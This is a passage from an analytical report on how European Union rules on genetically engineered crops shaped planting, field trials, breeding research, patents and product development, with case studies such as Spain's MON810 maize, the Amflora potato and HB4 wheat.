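|---|---|---|
| Brazil, soybeans | 2003 | Over 90 percent by 2014 |
| Brazil, maize | 2008 | 97 percent in 2023 |
| Paraguay, soybeans | 2004 | 60 percent in the first year, over 90 percent by 2006 |
| India, cotton | 2002 | Over 90 percent within ten years |
| Sudan, cotton | 2012 | 98 percent within about four years |
| Australia, canola | 2008 | Under 30 percent after 15 years |
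| Philippines, maize | 2004 | Usually under 30 percent |

Brazil is the clearest case of adoption that was only delayed. Its farmers planted 70 million hectares of engineered crops in 2025, close to the American total, with largely the same traits. Paraguay adopted them even faster because seed was easy to get from Argentina and Brazil. Where the seed was legal and suited a large export crop, a late start made little difference after a decade.

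Australia is an exception because lifting a ban does not bring mass adoption when farmers already have a good substitute. Its states lifted their restrictions on engineered canola one by one from 2008, but most farmers kept growing conventionally bred varieties that tolerate other weedkillers.

China was the fastest-growing large producer in 2025, with its engineered area up 79 percent in a year. It had grown Bt cotton since 1998 but held back engineered maize for another 25 years. Farmers planted about 267,000 hectares of engineered maize in trials in 2023 and 670,000 in 2024. In Genetic Literacy Project's *China leads Asia in its slow embrace of genetically modified crops* (2026), market analyst Nandini Roy Choudhury puts the 2025 area at roughly 3.3 million hectares, about 7 percent of the country's maize. AgbioInvestor expects engineered seed to eventually cover most of China's 43 million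 hectares of maize.

Choudhury says China now treats biotechnology as a matter of national security and wants to depend less on imports. If so, China fits the competition-dependent thesis well, since its government kept a restriction for decades and dropped it when it began to fear depending on rivals. But this is one analyst's interpretation, and China could also have opened the market because its own seed companies were ready.

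South Africa has about 94 percent of Africa's engineered crop area, while Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria have each planted a few thousand hectares. Ghana began growing an engineered cowpea in 2025. Developing countries have planted more engineered crops than industrial ones since 2012 and had 57 percent of the global area in 2024, according to ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026). But Inf'OGM calculates that Brazil accounted for 91 percent of the global growth in area between 2018 and 2024, and that Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada still had 85 percent of the total.

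A few countries have stopped growing engineered crops or cut back sharply. Burkina Faso grew Bt cotton from 2008 to 2015 and then gave it up, reportedly because the varieties yielded too little. Mexican farmers began growing engineered cotton in 1998 and had 171,000 hectares in 2014, but the government has approved no new cultivation permits since 2019, and by 2023 about 10,000 hectares remained. Mexico is a small case, but it suggests that a technology can be removed even after farmers depend on it.

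### Europe's one crop

Spanish farmers have grown MON810 every year since 1998. Their area peaked in 2013 and had roughly halved by 2024.

| Year | Spain (hectares) | Portugal (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 53,226 | – |
| 2008 | 79,269 | – |
| 2013 | 136,962 | – |
| 2016 | 129,081 | – |
| 2019 | 107,127 | – |
| 2021 | 96,606 | 4,321 |
| 2022 | 67,620 | 2,290 |
| 2023 | about 46,300 | about 1,700 |
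| 2024 | 69,411 | 906 |
| 2025 | almost 70,000 (estimate) | – |

The Spanish figures up to 2019 come from the ministry, those for 2021 and 2022 from Inf'OGM's *Europe*, and those for 2023 from AgbioInvestor. The figures for 2024 come from *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), a review by Anses, the French food and environmental safety agency. The 2025 estimate comes from Guerrero (2025), *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report by the USDA's Madrid office.

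France, Germany and Spain had the same approved seed under the same EU law. AgbioInvestor dates planting in France and Germany from 2004 to 2008, and both governments banned the crop around 2008. Spain did not ban it, and its planted area rose by more than 70 percent between 2008 and 2013. The bans ended planting in two countries where some farmers had chosen the seed.

How much MON810 French and German farmers would have planted without the bans depends on the corn borer. Spanish law is the same in Aragon and Andalusia, but Aragon had almost 33,000 hectares of MON810 in 2024 and Andalusia had 319. About three quarters of Spain's MON810 grows in the Ebro valley, where the borer is endemic. A fair test would compare French, German and Spanish fields with similar borer damage, but the planting records do not measure damage, so they support only a wide range of estimates. At Portugal's 2023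 planting rate, MON810 would have made up 2.5 percent of French and German maize. At Spain's 2014 rate, it would have made up about a third.

Planting in the rest of the EU suggests that the bans were not the only reason farmers grew little MON810. Farmers in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania also grew it, and all three countries had stopped by 2016, although their governments were among the nine that did not opt out of cultivation in 2015. Ireland, Finland, Sweden and Estonia did not opt out either, and AgbioInvestor does not list any of them as a past or present grower. Even if every ban had ended in 2015, MON810 alone would probably not have raised Europe's planting of engineered crops to Iowa's level.

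### Why planting fell in Spain

Changes in water supply caused the sharpest swing in the area planted with MON810. Maize in Spain needs irrigation, so when reservoirs ran low, farmers turned to sunflowers and to more profitable tree crops such as almonds and olives. The MON810 area fell by almost a third in 2023. After the reservoirs refilled, farmers sowed more maize, and the area recovered by about half in one year.

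Water cannot explain the whole decline, because MON810 also fell as a share of the maize crop. Inf'OGM puts it at 32 percent of Spanish maize in 2014 and 16 percent in 2022. That comparison probably exaggerates the fall, since the 2022 figure counts both silage and grain maize, while the 2014 figure may count only grain. As a share of grain maize alone, the 2022 figure would be about 21 percent. The ministry's change of sowing density also exaggerates the fall in planted area. At the old density, the 2024 seed would cover about 77,600 hectares, 43 percent below the peak instead of 49. Even after both corrections, Spanish farmers were choosing the seed less often, although they could legally buy it.

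Guerrero gives several reasons. MON810 is an old product, and seed companies have less and less incentive to supply such a small market. Farmers outside the borer regions have no use for it. Food manufacturers avoid it because they would have to label their products, so nearly all of it goes into animal feed, and maize for feed sells for less than maize for human food.

Some of these reasons stem from European rules. The EU approved no newer trait for cultivation, so a Spanish farmer in 2025 could choose among 82 registered varieties that all carried the same 1998 insertion. In the United States, companies replaced such products long ago. The EU's labelling law also reduced what a farmer could earn from the crop. Regulation can thus reduce the area planted with a legal crop by blocking newer traits while conventional varieties improve. The area figures fit this explanation, but they would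 look much the same if Spanish farmers had found that borers were doing less damage. Telling the two explanations apart would take yearly pest counts and seed prices by province.

### Eating what Europe does not grow

European farmers feed their animals crops that they are not allowed to plant. Between July 2025 and 22 March 2026, the EU imported 8.92 million tonnes of soybeans, 47 percent from the United States and 32 percent from Brazil, according to Datagro's *Cumulative EU soybean imports for 2025/26 reach 8.921 million tons* (2026). Between July and 21 December 2025, it also imported 8.83 million tonnes of soybean meal, the protein-rich residue left after oil extraction, according to Commission data reported in Tridge's *The European Union in the 2025/26 marketing year reduced the import* (2025). Imports of both were lower than a year earlier, but soybean meal use in the previous season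 was the highest since 2008/09, according to eFeedLink (2026).

Most of this soy is engineered. About 95 percent of American soybeans and almost all Brazilian ones carry an engineered trait. If each country's exports contained the same share of engineered beans as its harvest, engineered beans from those two countries would make up about three quarters of the EU's soybean imports. The true share may be lower, because Brazil's remaining conventional soybeans go mainly to European buyers. In Spain, where Guerrero has better data, conventional meal makes up barely 2 percent of sales.

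Growing those 8.92 million tonnes of beans at American yields would take about 2.5 million hectares, about 36 times the EU's area of MON810. Labelling helps to explain why Europeans accept this. EU law requires a label on food made from engineered crops but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate them. Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label, but livestock farmers had no such reason to change their feed.

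EU approvals show the same split between importing engineered crops and growing them. The Commission has authorised many of these crops for import only. *EU Authorizes and Renews Importation of Four GM Crops* (ISAAA, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Commission authorised one new maize and renewed permission for another maize, an oilseed rape and a soybean, none of them for cultivation. People who worry about engineered crops in European fields have largely got their way, but those who hoped to keep the technology out of the European food chain have not.

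Most of the imported soy does not count as displacement. Europe has bought soy from the Americas since before engineered seed existed, and Spain grew only 9,900 tonnes of soybeans in 2024, against annual imports of nearly six million tonnes of beans and meal. Legal engineered seed might have raised the Spanish crop, but it would not have closed a gap that large.

Maize is a better example of European rules shifting trade. American sales of maize to Spain collapsed after 1998, because American farmers were planting varieties that the EU had not yet approved for import and shippers could not separate them from approved ones. For about two decades, Spanish buyers bought instead from other EU countries, Brazil and Ukraine. American exports have since recovered in some years, partly because EU approvals now lag less, and Guerrero expected more than two million tonnes in the 2024/25 season.

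Planting figures count only seed that reached the market, so they cannot show redirection or foreclosure. Rice and wheat cover about 388 million hectares worldwide. In 2023 engineered varieties occupied about 90,000 of those hectares, but the planting figures do not explain why the area was so small.

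## Research records: where trials, patents and laboratories went

Seed companies and research institutes work on an engineered crop for eight to twelve years before it reaches the market, according to Lheureux and Menrad (2004) in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*. Research records therefore include work on crops that never reached a farm. Europe lost much of this work after 1998, but it is harder to establish how much moved abroad and how much stopped.

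### Field trials

Anyone who wants to test an engineered crop outdoors in the EU must first notify the national authority. The authority sends a summary to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, whose database goes back to 1991. Notifications peaked at 264 in 1997 and fell to 56 in 2002, according to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). The moratorium left companies little reason to pay for the tests required for approval, although it did not ban field trials.

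Sources report that notifications of EU field trials of genetically modified plants fell by 76, 80 or 87 percent, and all three figures come from one study for the JRC, Libeau-Dulos, Rodriguez-Cerezo and colleagues' *Review of GMOs under research and development and in the pipeline* (2003). Lheureux and Menrad, who worked on the study, give 76 percent for the period from 1998 to 2001, when notifications fell to 61. Mitchell's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003) gives 87 percent, comparing 254 requests in 1998 with an estimated 33 in 2002. *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a CORDIS announcement of the same results, gives about 80 percent, which looks like 76 rounded up.

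The estimate for 2002 was too low. If the Commission's later count of 56 notifications is right, the fall from 1998 to 2002 was 78 percent. The two counts peak in different years, one in 1998 and the other in 1997, but a fall of between three quarters and four fifths fits both.

The researchers expected trials to surge once the EU's new directive took effect in October 2002. Joyce Tait, who studied innovation at Edinburgh University, told Mitchell that it was rational for companies to wait until then. Notifications recovered to 111 in 2007, but new member states made up much of the rise. Romania, which joined that year, received 14, and the countries that had joined in 2004 received 17. The fifteen older members received about 80, less than a third of the peak.

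Notifications then collapsed a second time. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counted 868 from 2002 to 2018, about half as many as in the previous decade. The annual number fell by 89 percent over the last eight of those years, to about ten. By then the moratorium had been over for years, but the EU was still approving almost nothing for cultivation.

Public hostility contributed too. Activists destroyed many trials, and small companies could least afford the loss. But hostility does not explain the second collapse well, because it seems to have been fading. Ichim reports that 63 percent of EU citizens worried about engineered ingredients in food in 2005 and 27 percent in 2019. The figure was still 66 percent in 2010, and a drop that steep may partly reflect a change in how pollsters asked the question. Even so, nothing suggests that opposition grew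 while trials were disappearing.

Different kinds of organisations were running trials after each of the two collapses. Large companies filed 65 percent of notifications between 1991 and 2001 and almost 80 percent in 2007, and the Commission warned in its 2008 report that soon only multinationals might be able to afford trials. But *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* lists 48 trials from January 2015 to June 2020, and companies ran only about ten of them. Universities and public institutes ran the rest, led by the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences. France and Germany, once among the countries with the most trials, had none.

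US permits and notifications peaked at 1,141 in 2002, the year of Europe's low point, and stood at 867 in 2007. The raw figures exaggerate the gap because American developers must notify every year, while one European notification covered 2.6 years on average in the 1990s. Multiplying the European notifications by 2.6 raises the 1998 figure from 254 to about 660 and the 2001 figure from 61 to about 160. With American trials at roughly 1,000 a year, Europe went from about two thirds of the American level to about a sixth in three years. The comparison is rough because the number of sites per notification also varies, but no reasonable adjustment would remove a difference that large.

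Developers in both the EU and the US were losing interest in crops with altered quality, such as different starch or oil, so European law cannot explain much of the decline. In the EU, the share of notifications for such traits fell to 12 percent in 2001. In the US, the share of trials for food and industrial purposes fell from about 30 percent in 1995 to 17 percent in 2001 (Menrad 2004, *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*). A more likely reason for the decline is the cost of growing such crops and keeping them separate from ordinary ones.

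Between 1991 and 2001, developers notified European authorities of only 16 trials of plants engineered to make medicines and other health-related compounds, while the USDA issued 198 permits or acknowledgements for such plants between 1991 and mid-2002. In European laboratories, 11 percent of engineered-plant projects involved these compounds, but very few of those projects reached field trials.

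The mix of crops narrowed as well. Maize rose from 26 percent of EU notifications in the 1990s to 57 percent between 2001 and 2007, while oilseed rape fell from 21 percent to 3 percent and sugar beet from 16 percent to 1 percent. Maize was the only crop with a European market, in Spain, so companies evidently kept testing the crop they could still hope to sell.

Gene editing has brought some trials back. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, reports about 100 in Europe since 2016, when a poplar became the first edited plant approved for a trial. The total includes trials in Britain, which has largely deregulated edited plants since leaving the EU, and trials of some plants that carry genes from close relatives. Maize and potatoes are the most common crops. *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* reports only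 five EU trials using CRISPR-Cas9 by June 2020, so most of the 100 probably came later, even allowing for different definitions.

All of those later EU trials took place after the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that GMO law covers edited plants. The ruling made trials more burdensome but did not forbid them, and public scientists in particular could continue. Still, a hundred EU trials in ten years is fewer than the number notified in 2007 alone.

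### What breeders said they cancelled

Trial records miss projects that ended in the laboratory. To find those, the 2003 study surveyed companies, universities and public institutes between February and April 2002, asking whether they had cancelled any research on engineered organisms in the previous four years. Menrad gives the answers by type of institution.

| Institution | Respondents | Share that had cancelled projects |
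|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

The Commission's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), gave 61 percent for the whole private sector.

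These percentages count institutions, not projects. A multinational that dropped one project out of fifty counts the same as a small firm that dropped its only one, so large companies may have scored highest partly because they had more projects to drop. Companies also routinely cancel research for reasons unrelated to regulation. Comparing these figures with cancellations by American companies in the same years would help show how much regulation mattered, but Menrad could not find comparable data.

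Respondents mainly blamed the law, which they found unclear or too demanding on safety testing, and an uncertain market in which consumers did not want the products. Between 16 and 21 percent of all respondents marked these reasons. Cost and doubt about whether the project would work also ranked fairly high, while few institutions blamed patents or a lack of partners or staff. Universities and public institutes more often mentioned funding and scientific feasibility, according to Mitchell. The legal and commercial reasons are hard to separate because the moratorium caused much of the market uncertainty.

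The 2018 ruling on gene editing prompted another survey. Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, questioned 62 breeding companies between January and May 2020, and *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020) reports the results. About 40 percent of the small and medium-sized companies and 33 percent of the large ones had stopped or reduced their gene-editing research. All the large companies had shifted product development towards markets outside the EU, as had about 20 percent of the others.

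Only about six of the 62 companies were large, so "33 percent" of the large companies means two firms and "all" means six. Jorasch argues that the effect was bigger than the number of companies implies, since large firms have the biggest research budgets. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about how much money moved.

Around half of the smaller companies kept their research at the same level, at least for some projects. Many breeders use gene editing in the laboratory to learn what a gene does, then breed for the useful version by conventional crossing. The resulting variety is not a GMO under EU law, so the ruling had little effect on this work. One company told Euroseeds that it had stopped using gene editing to develop products with partners and now used it only to find and check genes. In this small case, the ruling redirected the company's use of the technique.

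The companies had a strong interest in blaming the law, and every respondent could see which answers would help. Euroseeds ran the survey to supply evidence for a Commission study that could lead to new legislation, and Jorasch's job there was to promote plant breeding innovation. All the large companies and 86 percent of the medium-sized ones said they would invest, or invest more, if the EU stopped treating edited plants as GMOs. These answers about the future deserve the least weight because they didn't commit the companies to anything.

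The companies' reports of what they had already done are better evidence, although Euroseeds kept the company data confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The reports also differed, with many companies saying that little had changed. The trial database independently confirms the retreat reported in the 2003 survey. It cannot do the same for the 2018 ruling, because by then Europe had only about ten notifications a year, too few to show a further retreat.

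Wesseler, Politiek and Zilberman (2019), in *The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies*, surveyed Dutch breeders after the ruling. According to Jorasch, they found that companies with major markets outside the EU intended to move research to those markets, and that the ruling strongly discouraged investment in CRISPR for vegetables. Academic economists ran the survey, which removes one source of bias, but the respondents were still breeders who wanted the law changed.

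### Papers and patents

Publication counts should show whether research declined, as distinct from product testing. Menrad compares innovation in the EU and the US but gives publication figures only for the EU. Biotechnology papers there increased strongly during the 1990s, but plant biotechnology was the only branch in which the EU's specialisation clearly fell between 1995–96 and 1999–2000. Menrad attributes the fall to the unclear legal situation and its "negative feedback on the science base".

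The dates make it doubtful that the moratorium caused the decline. It started only around 1998, and a paper published in 1999 usually reports experiments that began several years earlier. Scientists may have anticipated trouble, since support for engineered crops was already falling in most EU countries, but the halt in approvals cannot have caused most of a decline that began before it.

Other evidence also weakens the case for blaming European law. Philippe Vain of the John Innes Centre, a British plant research institute, analysed 4,545 publications on methods of putting genes into plants. Output had stagnated or declined in North America as well as Western Europe, and had grown only in Asia, according to ISAAA's *Upward Trend in Asian Publications on Transgenic Technology*. A critic of the study told SciDev.Net, a science news site, that this was normal for a new field, in which scientists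 first work out the methods and then apply them. Sawahel reported that Vain agreed in part but thought the decline was a bad sign, because countries that put more work into methods tended to publish more on applications too.

European plant scientists took up gene editing early. *Use of CRISPR systems in plant genome editing* compares articles with agricultural applications from 2014 to 2017, of which Chinese teams published 22, American teams ten and European teams nine. The numbers are tiny, but on this evidence Europe was level with the United States just before the court ruling, and both were well behind China. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric‐Based Analysis of Global Trends and Collaborative Networks in Plant Genetic Engineering*, found a similar gap between China and the United States over three decades, with 2,613 Chinese papers and 904 American ones. They used narrow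 search terms and gave no European total. Permissive rules did not keep the United States ahead of China, so research funding and national priorities must matter a lot as well.

Europe is much further behind in patents. A patent family is the set of applications that protect one invention in different countries. Martin-Laffon, Kuntz and Ricroch (2019), in *Worldwide CRISPR patent landscape shows strong geographical biases*, compiled 2,072 families covering all uses of CRISPR. The United States had 872, China had 858, and Europe had far fewer. For plants alone, *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* gives shares of 60.5 percent for China, 26 percent for the United States and 8 percent for Europe. Europe had 17 of these plant families, six of them German and five Dutch. The shares are approximate, because they imply a total of about 215 families, while the article states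 262.

In a summary of the 2019 study, Ricroch and colleagues conclude that Europe's bans on engineered crops have badly damaged its biotechnology, including medicine. But the summary also reports that Europe trailed in every sector, which weakens that conclusion because the EU never had a moratorium on engineered medicines. Scientists could also patent an edited plant in Europe without permission to grow it. The bans may have contributed by discouraging investors, but American laboratories pioneered gene editing and the Chinese state invested heavily in biotechnology, and either would have been enough to leave Europe behind. The study also covers filings from before the 2018 ruling, when breeders did not yet know how the EU would classify edited plants.

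The number of plant patents has since grown greatly. Modder and Palazzoli (2025), in *CRISPR Technology 2025*, a study for the Swiss patent office, found 5,152 patent families covering CRISPR-modified plants. Filings in China are still rising, but filings in the rest of the world peaked in 2019. Although that drop came straight after the European ruling, European law is unlikely to be the main cause, because the United States accounts for most CRISPR patents from outside China.

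China's lead is also less impressive than it looks from the totals, because only 8.3 percent of its CRISPR filings extend to other countries. Outside China, companies hold most of the plant patents, and the largest holders include the French company Limagrain and the German company Bayer, which owns Monsanto. European companies have therefore kept a considerable share of the technology, wherever they do the work. *Mapping CRISPR research, innovation, and diffusion activities in agriculture*, which covers papers, patents and companies up to 2022, likewise describes China as dominant but finds that the US and the EU still innovate. It also rates German scholarship very highly.

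### Companies that left and work that stopped

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It stopped developing and selling engineered crops meant only for European farmers, among them the Amflora starch potato, and closed research sites in Germany and Sweden. BASF said the reason was that many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. It kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent, so part of the research stayed in Europe, but the company directed it toward American markets.

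In July 2013, Monsanto said it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new engineered crops in the EU, apart from the renewal of MON810, because it saw no commercial prospects. The decision moved hardly any research. The company kept selling conventional seed in Europe and seeking approval for imports. It had developed the engineered crops mainly for the Americas, so they remained available elsewhere even though European farmers lost the chance to plant them.

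The Dutch potato breeder HZPC has run trials in Canada, a clear case of displacement. Canada decides whether a plant needs review based on its traits, regardless of the technique used to produce it.

These cases do not establish that Europe's research as a whole emigrated. Philippe Busquin, then the EU's research commissioner, warned in 2003 that the climate was "scaring European biotech companies and research centres away". Lheureux and Menrad expected young plant scientists to follow, but they did not count any who had left. Company announcements are also a poor sample, because a multinational issues a press release when it moves its headquarters, while a small breeder can drop a project without announcing it.

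Between 1998 and 2001 the annual number of EU trial notifications fell by 193, or about 500 once adjusted for the American practice of notifying annually. The American total stayed between about 900 and 1,150 a year, so, as a rough estimate, at most about half of the lost trials can have moved to the United States, even if Europe caused all of the variation. Some work may have gone to Asia or South America, where trials were increasing, but much of it probably never took place.

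Breeders cannot move a field trial as easily as a laboratory. A trial shows how a plant performs in a particular soil and climate, and it produces the data that a regulator wants. A company that stops trying to sell sugar beet in Belgium has no reason to test sugar beet bred for Belgium in Minnesota.

Abandoning a trial did not always mean losing an invention. Herbicide tolerance made up 42 percent of the traits in European notifications between 1991 and 2001, and most of these trials were of maize, oilseed rape or sugar beet. Companies were developing the same trait for American farmers, so many of the abandoned trials would only have adapted an existing product to European conditions. Small firms and public institutes worked on a wider range of plants, including fruit, vegetables, flowers and trees, and on traits such as disease resistance. If the rules ended any work that nobody took up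 elsewhere, it was most likely work of this kind, although the survey of cancelled projects did not record what each project was about.

Mergers can explain only a small part of the fall in European trials. Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc formed Aventis in 1999, and Novartis and AstraZeneca combined their crop businesses as Syngenta in 2000. Companies usually close duplicate programmes after a merger, which would reduce trials even under friendly laws. But the merged companies also worked in the United States, where trials peaked in 2002.

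Patents may matter more for gene editing. Testbiotech's *New GE and food plants* describes how Corteva, formed by the merger of Dow and DuPont, controls access to many of the patents that breeders need, including a pool of about 50 that it set up in 2018. Some of the smaller companies in the Euroseeds survey named access to patents as an obstacle, while the large ones did not see it as a priority.

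Weak demand is harder to separate from regulation. The labelling law discouraged food manufacturers from using engineered ingredients, and companies doubted that farmers would buy seed whose harvest was hard to sell. In the Euroseeds survey, some companies said that in many cases even wheat and rice would not earn back the cost of EU approval. A market can be too small because few people want the product or because approval costs too much, and a company can cancel a project without knowing which matters more.

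A company's size affected whether its work moved or stopped. Large companies could continue their projects on other continents, where they already had laboratories and customers. Most small and medium-sized breeders sell mainly within the EU and could not move their work. Jorasch expects that when the law changes, large companies will bring in products and experience from abroad, while small ones will have to restart projects they dropped or start new ones.

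## Product records: which crops and traits were developed

If nobody else took up the projects that small European breeders and public institutes dropped, some crops and traits should be missing from the market worldwide.

### Four crops and two traits

Four crops made up more than 99 percent of the world's engineered area in 2024, and soybeans alone made up half. Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) lists 105.1 million hectares of engineered soybeans, 68.4 million of maize, 24.8 million of cotton and 10.4 million of canola, a type of oilseed rape. Animals eat most of the soybean meal and much of the maize, and cotton is mainly a fibre, so shoppers seldom see engineered crops as recognisable foods.

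The traits are just as few. Input traits help a farmer grow the crop, while quality traits change the harvest, for example its oil, starch, colour or vitamins. *Nutritional enhancement in plants* puts input traits at 99.9 percent of all engineered crops grown. The list of events, or separate gene insertions, is more varied. *Genetically modified foods and human health* estimates that about 440 events give herbicide tolerance and about 370 give insect resistance, together about 80 percent of the total. About 110 change the quality of the product, and about 30 give disease resistance.

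Companies have also won approval for many crops that hardly anyone plants. Regulators in some 40 countries had approved nearly 200 events in 29 crops by 2016, according to CAST (2024), an American agricultural science council. ISAAA counts more than 20 engineered crops grown in 2024, including a high-yield eucalyptus and a glowing petunia. Approval therefore cannot be the only obstacle to a large market for a crop that works.

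The first engineered food on sale, the Flavr Savr tomato, was aimed at shoppers. Calgene, a Californian company, launched it in 1994 with a change that slowed softening and extended its shelf life. Lukasiewicz and Smulders (2026) explain in *Market introduction of plant varieties and products with gene-edited traits* that it sold well at first but cost too much to grow and ship, because Calgene had little experience with tomatoes. It disappeared from American shops in 1997. In Britain, a labelled paste made from engineered tomatoes sold well at a 20 percent lower price until hostile media coverage cut sales from 1998. Both products failed even though regulators had approved them.

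### The decline in quality traits

Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett, two agricultural economists and a plant scientist, studied why so few quality traits followed. Their 2009 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, which UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* summarises, used two surveys. One covered the history of 558 quality innovations, and the other covered 49 that might be ready by 2015.

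Work on quality traits such as flower colour and fruit ripening levelled off around 1998 and then declined. The researchers had expected it to grow through the 1990s as products reached the market, because scientists had made many of the breakthroughs in these two traits in the 1980s. Herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant crops moved through development fairly quickly in the same period. Zilberman linked the decline in quality traits most closely to Europe's halt in approvals in 1998 and its effect on regulators in other countries. Those regulators were mostly worried about the early pest-control crops, so on this account the decline was a side effect.

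Europe's halt probably contributed to the decline. The timing fits, and a company planning a new food would have wanted European customers. But with only one turning point, in 1998, we cannot separate the halt's effect from those of other factors. The Flavr Savr had just failed, and the share of American field trials for food and industrial traits was already falling between 1995 and 2001. *Nutritional enhancement in plants* adds that nutritional traits are biologically more complex than herbicide tolerance, which a single gene can provide. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, also paid for part of the study.

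Some crops with quality traits eventually reached the market. In 2015 the United States approved the Arctic apple, which does not brown when cut, and in 2023 a purple tomato with a snapdragon gene went on sale to American gardeners. Companies have also sold soybeans with healthier oil and a pink pineapple. Quality traits therefore seem to have been delayed rather than prevented, although all of these products have small markets.

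### Two potatoes

Monsanto's NewLeaf potato made a Bt protein that kills the Colorado potato beetle, and later versions also resisted viruses. American farmers began growing it commercially in the mid-1990s and planted about 20,000 hectares at its peak, a few percent of the country's potatoes. In 1999 and 2000 the processor McCain and the crisp maker Frito-Lay told farmers they did not want engineered potatoes, and McDonald's told its suppliers the same. Monsanto stopped selling NewLeaf in 2001.

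Monsanto gave up its beetle-resistant NewLeaf potatoes after food companies refused to buy them, although no American regulator had withdrawn permission. The companies feared a consumer backlash, which the European controversy had made more likely, and a few of them bought so much of the crop that their refusal was enough. Farmers also had a good substitute in imidacloprid, an insecticide new to potatoes in 1995 that killed both the beetles and the aphids that spread viruses. NewLeaf is therefore weak evidence about regulation and better evidence about the power of a few large buyers. Engineered potatoes returned in 2015, when the American company J.R. Simplot began selling varieties that bruise less and form less acrylamide, a suspected carcinogen, during frying. Beetle-resistant potatoes have not returned to American farms in the 25 years since Monsanto gave up.

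European law had a far more direct effect on Amflora, BASF's starch potato. Ordinary potato starch mixes two molecules, amylose and amylopectin. Makers of paper and adhesives want only amylopectin, so BASF's scientists suppressed the gene for amylose. The first application for EU approval dates from 1996. EFSA judged the potato safe, but the Commission approved it only in 2010, after BASF had sued over the delay. Farmers planted about 250 hectares that year. BASF dropped the potato in 2012, and in 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had made a procedural error.

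The starch industry got amylopectin potatoes by other methods. The Dutch cooperative Avebe sells starch from Eliane, an amylopectin potato that breeders produced without genetic engineering. In 2009 Germany's Fraunhofer Institute announced another, which its scientists had found by treating potatoes with a mutation-causing chemical and screening the results. EU law exempts that method from its rules on genetically modified organisms. Amflora is a clear case of redirection, in which the rules changed the technique and left the product much the same. A determinist could fairly say that demand for amylopectin led to the product despite the rules.

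### Wheat and its foreign buyers

Monsanto also developed a glyphosate-tolerant spring wheat and applied for approval in the United States and Canada in 2002, but shelved the project in May 2004. The FDA finished its review that summer without objecting, so American regulation did not stop the wheat. Foreign buyers had much more influence on Monsanto's decision.

The United States exported about half of its wheat. Shared elevators mix grain from many farms before loading it onto trains and ships, so if some farmers in a district had grown engineered wheat, traces would have ended up in shipments of their neighbours' wheat. The EU allowed no traces of an unapproved event in food, and it required a label if an approved one made up more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Meat from animals fed engineered soy needed no label, but people eat most of this wheat directly as bread and pasta, which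 the labelling rule covered. Buyers in Europe and Japan warned that they would buy wheat elsewhere if American farmers grew engineered varieties.

The new seed would have made weed control easier for the farmers who planted it, but every wheat grower in the region would have shared the loss of customers. In a 2003 study commissioned by a farm group that opposed the crop, Iowa State University economist Robert Wisner estimated that the United States could lose 30 to 50 percent of its exports of this type of wheat. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold most of western Canada's wheat, also opposed the crop. Monsanto gave the shrinking area of spring wheat as a reason for stopping. The area was in fact shrinking, and the smaller market made a dispute with buyers even less worthwhile.

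An accident in 2013 showed that the fear was reasonable. A farmer in Oregon found a few plants of Monsanto's unapproved wheat in a field, and Japan and South Korea suspended purchases of some American wheat for weeks, even though no commercial shipment had tested positive.

Rules in Europe and Asia thus helped determine what farmers in North Dakota could plant, even though their own government had no objection. *The EU's GM crop conundrum*, by Garcia-Alonso, Novillo and colleagues, describes the same effect in poorer countries, where farmers may go without an engineered crop for fear of losing exports to the EU. Brazil's insect-resistant sugarcane may be an example. Inf'OGM reports that farmers grew only 400 hectares of one variety in 2018, partly because European sugar buyers were reluctant. Another reason is that Brazilian borers were already resistant to the plant's toxin.

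Engineered wheat eventually reached the market through the Argentine company Bioceres, whose HB4 wheat carries a sunflower gene that helps it yield more in dry conditions. Argentina approved it in 2020 on condition that Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat, accepted it first. American growers, by contrast, had to worry about customers on several continents. Brazil cleared the flour in 2021, and Argentina let Bioceres sell the seed in 2022. Brazil then allowed farmers to grow the wheat in 2023, and the USDA cleared it in 2024. AgroLatam's *GM crops hit record highs* treats the Latin American approvals as the start of a new phase, although the area planted is still tiny.

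Engineered wheat in general was delayed by 18 years, from Monsanto's withdrawal to the first open sale. HB4 wheat also tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. Glyphosate-tolerant wheat is still unavailable 22 years after the withdrawal, which is close to foreclosure. But American wheat farmers have a partial substitute in Clearfield wheat, which breeders produced by chemical mutation and which tolerates a different weedkiller. No importer requires approval for it as an engineered crop. Farmers therefore lost less than the absence of glyphosate-tolerant wheat suggests.

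### What approval costs and who can pay

Companies pay much the same for an approval whether they expect to sell seed to a million farms or to a hundred. The best-known estimate of the cost of bringing one new trait to market is $115 million, from a 2022 survey by AgbioInvestor for CropLife International, the pesticide and seed industry's association. Regulatory studies and paperwork account for $43.2 million of this, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024).

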